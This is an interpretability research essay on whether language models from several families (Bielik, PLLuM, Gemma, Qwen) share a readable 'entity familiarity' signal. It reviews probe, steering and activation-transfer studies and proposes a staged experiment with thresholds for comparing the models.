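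The comparison group also mixes obscure with invented athletes, so the direction may combine familiarity with how popular the athlete is, whether they exist and how their name is spelled. Brzezinka steered at every position, including the words of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the familiarity signal at the end of the question normally leads to the refusal.

### Three families that never decline

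Brzezinka chose Gemma-4-12B because it was the only model with refusals to steer. For each of the 320 test entities, he sampled five answers from the largest model in each family.

| Model | Answers about real entities that decline | Answers about invented entities that decline |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
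| Gemma-4-12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

One explanation is that the other three families represent familiarity differently, in a form that cannot trigger a refusal. Another is that they have the same representation as Gemma, but training never attached a policy of declining to it. Suppose the probability of declining is

P(decline) = σ(c − k·s)

where s is the familiarity score, k is how strongly the model acts on it, and c is its general readiness to decline. The second explanation corresponds to k = 0. But a model could also have a positive k and a very low c. With k = 2 and c = −15, even an extremely unfamiliar name with s = −3 would lead to a refusal only about once in 8,000 answers.

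All of these possibilities predict no refusals in 1,600 answers, so the counts cannot distinguish them. Steering the other three models might show whether c is low or k is zero, but whether steering can make them decline is untested. Brzezinka leaves open why one model family would act on the signal and another would not.

The prompt may also matter. Brzezinka's questions do not mention the option of declining. When Sadeghi and Becker allowed "I don't know" on PopQA, Qwen3.5-9B declined most of the questions it could not answer. That model is newer than Qwen3-14B, and the questions were different, but the result shows that a Qwen model can decline when the prompt allows it.

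Gemma-4-12B's own policy varies with the type of entity. It declined in 52 to 64% of answers about real people, depending on the domain, but in only 3% of answers about real cities. A lack of readable familiarity is unlikely to be the cause, because in the earlier dataset Gemma's probes were weakest on athletes and musicians. Brzezinka interprets the pattern as caution about biographies. Another possible explanation is that the model can give a safe answer about an unfamiliar place, such as that it is a village in Poland. In either case, a model can have a familiarity signal for two kinds of entity but decline far more often for one of them. Two model families could likewise both have the signal but differ in how often they decline.

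### Six readouts of one distinction

The clearest evidence that readable information may not control behaviour comes from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, by Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (June 2026). They tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. They could tell the two groups of questions apart in six ways.

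| Readout | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | layer 5 onward | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head | layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Spread of the top five next-token predictions | layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One neuron | layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One sparse-autoencoder latent | layer 22 | active on 88% of invented, 0% of real |
| Length of the name's input vector | before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

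The last readout is 83% accurate from the input vector, which depends only on the token, so the names themselves reveal much of the answer. Some of the other readouts' accuracy may also come from the names.

Despite this information, the model made something up for about 70% of the invented entities. Galeone and colleagues then tried to use their findings to change its behaviour. Amplifying the latent up to 50 times did not change the refusals, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best separated the groups. Adding the difference between the two groups' average states, which separates them perfectly, made the model decline less often. A direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" reduced fabrication to about 40%.

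Some of these failures are less conclusive than the title suggests. The difference in averages isn't inert, since it had an effect, though in the wrong direction. The latent was in layer 22 of 26, so amplifying it could not influence the two attention heads, in layers 18 and 20, that Ferrando and colleagues identified as retrieving facts about entities. This may explain why one team controlled refusals with a latent and the other could not, although both used Gemma 2 2B.

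Galeone and colleagues give more weight to the angle between two directions. They built a refusal direction from the output weights for words such as "cannot" and compared it with the direction built from cautious openings, which also separates the groups almost perfectly. The cosine between the two was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models from three families. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama declined every question about an invented entity, while a small Qwen model declined 40% and Gemma mostly fabricated answers. They conclude that detecting an unknown entity and acting on that detection are separate computations. In their account, Gemma detects without acting, and Llama acts by some path other than the measured direction.

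The behavioural difference is informative, but the angle between the directions is weak evidence for separate computations. In model J, the familiarity direction (1, 0) and the declining direction (0, 1) are at right angles, although familiarity alone determines whether J declines. This is possible because a layer can read one direction and write to another. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered, and they acknowledge that some information about which entities are real must affect whether Llama refuses.

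They also tried rotating the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On new questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real entities. They didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions. In the preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the rotation produced only one more refusal, so it may contribute little.

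The two detection directions found in Gemma, one from average states and one from output words, had a cosine of only 0.11. A single model can therefore have more than one direction that separates real from invented names, and these directions can be nearly perpendicular and affect its behaviour differently. A direction from Bielik could match one of those in Gemma but not the one that affects refusals.

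Different model families can also respond similarly to steering without sharing the same geometry. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, steered three families, each with directions taken from that family. Steering raised abstention on the study's control questions from 25% to 57% in Gemma, from 16% to 50% in LLaVA and from 11% to 60% in Qwen, although the angles among the directions were specific to each family.

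### Moving a state from one model to another

All of these experiments steer a model with its own directions or latents. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, instead moved whole hidden states between models. He trained a small network to predict one model's middle-layer state for a question from another model's state for the same question. For three pairs of models, the predicted state was closest to the actual state for the correct question, out of 20 questions, in 45 to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance.

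He then inserted the predicted state into the second model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and generated 25 tokens. He tested whether the generated text was closer to the original question than to the 19 others. As a control, he inserted the state for a wrong question.

| Transfer | Correct state found | Text matches, real state | Text matches, wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
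| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Even the positive result is fragile. It consists of 7 matches in 30 trials (corrected p = 0.047), with three trials for each of ten questions. If the matches came from only three questions, a test that counted each question once would give p = 0.25. The matching texts also rarely answered the question. For example, after receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

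The failures in Mistral-7B are more useful here, because the predicted states were accurate enough to identify the question but had no detectable effect on the text. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests several possible causes, including the choice of layer, the model's size and its lack of instruction tuning. He also mentions the model's 4-bit precision, but Phi-3-mini had the same precision, so that alone cannot explain the difference.

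### What a causal test of familiarity would add

Sadeghi and Becker used a fitted map to transfer a direction for "unknown" questions between other models. The corresponding experiment for familiarity would map Bielik-11B's direction into Gemma-4-12B and compare its effect on refusals with that of Gemma's own direction.

A carried probe could get a high AUROC by reading only spelling, but adding a direction for spelling presumably wouldn't make Gemma decline a question about Lewandowski. If adding Bielik's direction did, and adding carried directions for other properties did not, that would be good evidence that Bielik's direction corresponds to one that Gemma can use.

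It would not show that familiarity has the same causal role in both models, because Bielik has no refusals. Comparing causal roles requires a behaviour that both models have. Ferrando and colleagues used one that might work. They asked "Are you sure you know" a named entity and measured the balance between "Yes" and "No" as they steered the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity and unknown-entity directions moved this balance as expected, although the known-entity direction had only a slight effect.

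Failure would be much harder to interpret. The map might not preserve the direction, or the strength might be wrong for the target model, since Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in Qwen and 1 in Llama. The mapped direction might also match one that Gemma's later layers don't use. Even a perfect map between identical representations would not guarantee an effect, because J's familiarity direction would not change any answer in K.

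## Which experiments would decide the question for these models?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a transfer or similarity test of these familiarity readouts. Brzezinka says the stronger claim would need such tests but reports none. The follow-up work he mentions is instead about why one model family acts on familiarity and the others do not.

The nearest published comparison, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico (2026)*, looks for "entity cells", single neurons each tied to one entity, using the same 200 PopQA entities in every model. The results were clearest in Qwen models and weaker in four other families, where the chosen neurons tended to lie deeper and across a broader range of layers. But the paper applies the same method to each model separately, as Brzezinka does with probes.

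The missing tests would take little computation. Running Brzezinka's 1,440 names through the twelve models and two of their ancestors takes 20,160 short forward passes, and the earlier measurements on Bielik needed only one workstation. Brzezinka states that his code, dataset and the exact model versions are available online, and anyone with the model weights can recompute the hidden states.

The design that follows is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and its thresholds are suggestions.

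### Start with related models

If a probe failed to transfer from Bielik to Gemma-4, the cause could be the map, the layers or the test names. It therefore makes sense to start with pairs in which one model is derived from the other, because they very likely share a representation.

| Pair | Relation | Gradation of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-8B, Llama 3.1 8B | further training on Polish text | 0.36, 0.19 |
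| PLLuM-12B, Mistral NeMo 12B | further training on Polish text | 0.28, 0.10 |
| Bielik-11B, Bielik-7B | pruning and distillation | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B | different families, both trained on much Polish text | 0.57, 0.28 |
| Bielik-11B, Gemma-4-12B | different families | 0.57, 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3-14B | different families, neither centred on Polish | 0.09, 0.11 |

The four largest models form six cross-family pairs, and the table lists three of them. Before counting a pair as unrelated, one should check both models' technical reports for a common ancestor, because a developer can start a national model from another developer's weights, as PLLuM's developers did.

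The two PLLuM models have the same architecture and tokenizer as the models they were built from. A probe from Llama 3.1 8B can therefore run on PLLuM-8B without any map, and it will probably work if further training left the coordinates mostly in place. *PLLuM (2025)*, the paper on the model family, describes training first on Polish-centred text and then on examples of instructions, so comparing PLLuM-8B with the base version of Llama mixes the effects of the two stages. Adding Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a third model would help to separate them.

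Bielik-7B (full name Bielik-Minitron-7B) is a cut-down copy of Bielik-11B. In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) describe how they removed parts of the larger model and trained the rest to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. The smaller model has 40 layers instead of 50 but the same width of 4,096. The distillation loss compares only the models' outputs, not their intermediate states, and the smaller model then received its own instruction tuning, so any match between the two models' middle layers would be mostly inherited from Bielik-11B.

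Relative depth is a poor way to match layers between these two models. The probe in Bielik-11B works best on athletes at layer 31. After ten layers were removed, the corresponding layer could be anywhere from 21 to 31, depending on which ones were removed. Matching by relative depth would pick layer 25, which is right only if six of the ten removed layers came before layer 31.

How layers are matched also affects the results when the models come from different families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps (2026)* transferred hidden states from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-1.5B and applied Qwen's own probe to them. The AUROC was 0.555 when layers were paired by relative depth, 0.592 when they were paired by CKA, and 0.619 with a learned map between many layers at once. A familiarity experiment should use one set of names to settle its rule for choosing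 layers and a different set for the test itself.

The related pairs show how high each measure gets when two probes almost certainly read the same representation. They also include a known difference: PLLuM-8B's scores follow popularity much better than Llama 3.1 8B's. A method that detected no difference between those two models would not be sensitive enough to use on Bielik and Gemma-4.

These experiments could also settle a smaller question about how training on Polish text made more Polish names familiar to PLLuM-8B. The training either moved those names along a direction that Llama already had or created a new one. If Llama's probe, applied to PLLuM-8B, follows popularity about as well as PLLuM-8B's own probe, the training more likely used the existing direction.

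The table's order is only an expectation. For probes that detect unsafe content, Bakker and Louizos found that transfer depended more on which models were the source and target than on whether they matched in family or size. Qwen2.5-3B was the worst target, with an average AUROC of 0.713, almost 0.17 below its own anchored probe. So every model should serve as both source and target. If every transfer into Gemma-4 failed but transfers among the other three families worked, the problem would be specific to Gemma-4.

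### Separate names and enough of them

The experiment needs four non-overlapping sets: neutral texts to fit the map, names to train the probes, a small set of names to choose layers and penalties, and the test names. An invented name that closely resembles a real one, such as Roman Lewandowicz, should go into the same set as that real name.

With n test names, a correlation of zero has a 95% margin of about

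1.96 / √(n − 3)

Brzezinka's evaluation set contains 240 real entities, which gives a margin of error of 0.13. Training the probes on new names, collected from Wikidata by the same procedure, would free all 1,200 of his real entities for testing and reduce the margin to 0.06. Each domain has 300 names and a margin of 0.11, but averaging the four domains' correlations brings the margin back to 0.06. This average is better than a single correlation over all the names because it cannot pick up differences between domains, such as athletes and cities.

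The margin reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of names. With only four model families, even a precise result for the six pairs is weak evidence about a fifth family.

Polish entities alone are also a poor basis for comparing Gemma-4 with Qwen3, because Qwen3's scores hardly vary with the popularity of those entities. A second dataset of people and places from many countries, again sorted by page views, would give all the models a range of familiar and unfamiliar entities.

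### Correlating the two models' scores

The first measurement is the correlation between the scores that the two models' own probes give to the same real entities, with invented names excluded. It doesn't require a map between the two models' representations.

Noise in the probes lowers this correlation even if the models agree perfectly. The usual correction is

r_corrected = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

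where r_AB is the observed correlation between models A and B. The other two terms are reliabilities, meaning how well two measurements of the same model agree with each other. If the observed correlation is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.75, then

0.45 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.45 / 0.775 = 0.58

To measure reliability, researchers can split the training names into two halves and train a separate probe on each. Both of model A's probes then score the test names, and r_AA is the correlation between their scores. For r_AB, the scores from A's first-half probe should be correlated with those from B's second-half probe, and vice versa, because two probes trained on the same names could share accidental errors that would make the models look more similar than they are. Using a different wording of the question for each half would also count sensitivity to the wording as noise.

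The correction also widens the margin of error. With 1,200 names, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.49, which becomes 0.52 to 0.64 after correction, and somewhat wider if the reliabilities' own errors are included. The correction is nearly useless when a probe is unreliable. For example, reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would turn a margin of 0.06 into 0.15. This could easily happen with Gemma-4 or Qwen3 on Polish names, where much of the variation among real entities may be noise.

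Some agreement between scores will come from popularity. If two scores had nothing else in common, they would correlate at roughly the product of their gradations. That product is 0.57 × 0.28 = 0.16 for Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B, and 0.05 for Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B. If the Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B scores correlated at 0.45, controlling for page views would lower the correlation to 0.37. The experiment should control for the score of a spelling-only classifier in the same way.

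This step is also the only main comparison that can include dispersion, because dispersion cannot be transferred through a map. Bielik-11B and Bielik-7B might allow a closer comparison, because the neurons that survived pruning started out identical in both models.

### Carrying the probe

A high correlation would show that two models rank names alike, but not that their hidden spaces correspond. Testing for correspondence requires mapping the probe from one model's hidden space to the other's and measuring how much of its performance it retains.

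If the two models' scores correlate strongly, questions about famous and obscure people are poor text for fitting the map. A map fitted on them will almost inevitably yield a familiarity direction in the target model, so the transfer adds little evidence beyond the correlation.

The main result should therefore come from a map fitted on unrelated text, with a check of how much of the probe's direction that text covers. A second map, fitted on the same text plus unlabelled questions, would help to interpret a failure. If transfer fails with both maps, missing coverage is a less likely cause. If transfer works only with the second map, the result is ambiguous.

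Retention should be measured by comparing well-known real names with obscure ones, because a probe that uses only spelling can do well at separating real names from invented ones. Brzezinka suggests a related control that uses real entities that appeared after a model's training ended. Their names are as natural as any others, but the model should have learned nothing about them.

### Names that only one model knows

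To rule out general fame as the explanation for high retention, an experiment needs names familiar to only one of the models. Brzezinka's data contain too few names familiar to Qwen3-14B but not to Bielik-11B. Qwen3-14B's rate of correct answers suggests that it knows about 35 of the 1,200 real entities, and Bielik-11B presumably knows most of those too.

One could look for more such names by asking the models about people from many countries. NameRank, the method in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You (2026)*, counts a model as recognising a name only if its answer contains a specific fact that the model could not have guessed. For 240 entities, switching from English to Chinese questions changed no group's recognition rate by more than 0.04. With an earlier version that gave partial credit, Chinese questions seemed to help with Chinese names, but the answers had only become longer. The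 stricter scoring is useful for comparing Polish and multilingual models, but it would count a name as unknown when the name is familiar to a model that remembers no facts about it.

It would be cleaner to create differences in which names the models know than to look for existing ones. An experimenter could invent 240 names and randomly assign 120 to Bielik-11B and the other 120 to Gemma-4-12B. They could then write several short biographies for each name and train each model further on the biographies of its own names. This would extend Gottesman and Geva's retraining experiment from one model to two.

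Because the names are randomly assigned to the models, the two groups should not differ in spelling or fame. One then fits the map between the two retrained models and applies Bielik's carried probe to Gemma-4's hidden states, which contain no information about which names Bielik learned. If the carried probe scores the names Gemma-4 learned higher than the others, it must be reading something Gemma-4 acquired in training. If it reads only spelling or general fame, its AUROC should be 0.5, with a margin of about 0.07 for two groups of 120 names.

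Before the test can start, Gemma-4's own familiarity probe, trained on ordinary names, has to separate the two groups. If it doesn't, the new training has not produced the kind of familiarity that the probe measures. This is a real possibility because a few paragraphs seen at the end of training may leave a different trace from thousands of mentions spread throughout it. The natural names are therefore worth testing, even though they are harder to match.

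A third version of the experiment uses the PLLuM pairs and needs no new training. The same probe scores two groups of names in both models: names that PLLuM-8B recognises but Llama 3.1 8B does not, and names that neither recognises. If the probe separates the groups much better in PLLuM-8B than in Llama 3.1 8B, spelling cannot easily explain the difference, because the names are spelled the same in both tests.

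### RSA within the familiarity directions

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) should use only the part of each model's representation space that predicts familiarity. One way is to train four probes per model, one for each domain, and describe every test name by its four scores. The distances between names, computed from these scores, can then be compared across models. Within one domain, 300 names give 44,850 pairwise distances, and shuffling names within the same popularity decile provides the baseline.

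RSA could reveal agreement that a single score misses, such as when one model keeps familiarity with people and with places in separate directions. It may add little for Bielik, where probes trained on one domain mostly work on the others and the four scores will probably be nearly identical. The comparison is more interesting for Gemma-4, whose probes transfer less well between domains. Error margins should be computed by resampling the 300 names, not the distances between them.

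### Interventions

Gemma-4-12B is the natural target for steering because it is the only one of these models that declines questions under Brzezinka's prompts. The experiment would be to transfer the familiarity directions from Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B into Gemma and compare their effects on refusals with the effect of Gemma's own familiarity direction. The controls would be directions for spelling and for the difference between people and places, also transferred into Gemma and added at the same strength.

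To show that the model's natural familiarity signal leads to refusals, Brzezinka says, one would need interventions at the end of the prompt on new entities, or evidence about the steps in between. An exchange of scores between two names would meet the first requirement. With w as a direction of length 1, the hidden state h of a famous name becomes

h′ = h + (w·h_inv − w·h) w

where h_inv is the state for an invented name at the same position. If Lewandowski's score is 2 and the invented athlete's is −2, this subtracts 4w. Everything at right angles to w stays the same, and the score takes a value that the model produces on its own. If refusals rise, the model uses the familiarity signal at that point, or something that varies along with it.

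One could apply the exchange in the other families to Ferrando and colleagues' question about whether the model is sure it knows the person. Here too, one should test the related pairs first, since one can insert a direction from Llama 3.1 8B into PLLuM-8B without a map.

### Thresholds and what each result would allow

Researchers should publish the thresholds before they look at any pair of models from different families. A corrected score correlation of at least 0.5 could count as high and one below 0.2 as low. Transfer could count as successful if it reaches at least 80% of the retention found in the related pairs, and as failed if it reaches less than 50%. On names known to one model, the transferred probe should keep at least half of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, and the interval around its AUROC should exclude 0.5. Results between these thresholds would be inconclusive.

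These numbers are partly arbitrary, but because retention is expressed relative to the related pairs, a cross-family probe at least does not have to do better than one transferred from a model to its own descendant.

| Scores among real names | Carried probe | Names known to one model | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | fails even in the related pairs | not informative | The method does not work, and nothing follows about the families. |
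| low | fails, with good coverage | not informative | The probes tested read different things, at least at these layers. |
| high | fails, with good coverage | not informative | The models rank names alike but encode the ranking in directions that the map does not connect. |
| high | succeeds | at chance | The carried probe reads a shared cue such as fame or spelling. This is no evidence of shared familiarity. |
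| low | succeeds | succeeds | The models share a familiarity direction but know different names. |
| high | succeeds | succeeds | The models share a familiarity direction and are familiar with much the same names. |

A high correlation combined with a failed transfer is the easiest pattern to misread. It would be wrong to take it as a near miss, because popularity alone could produce the correlation, as could a preference for ordinary spelling. If the correlation survived controls for both and the map covered the direction well, the models would have the same information in a different form. A nonlinear map might still connect the two forms, but a flexible enough map can connect almost anything, so that result would need much stricter controls.

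The fifth row may well describe Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B. If so, anyone who stopped after the first measurement would wrongly conclude that the models represent familiarity differently, when the difference came from their training data.

Steering can strengthen the conclusion in either of the last two rows. Suppose the direction carried over from Bielik changed Gemma-4's refusals about as much as Gemma-4's own direction did, and the control directions did not. Then the carried direction could influence Gemma-4's behavior as well as be used to read familiarity. If steering failed, the conclusions in those rows would still hold. Claiming that all four families share one representation would require a result from one of the last two rows for each of the six pairs.
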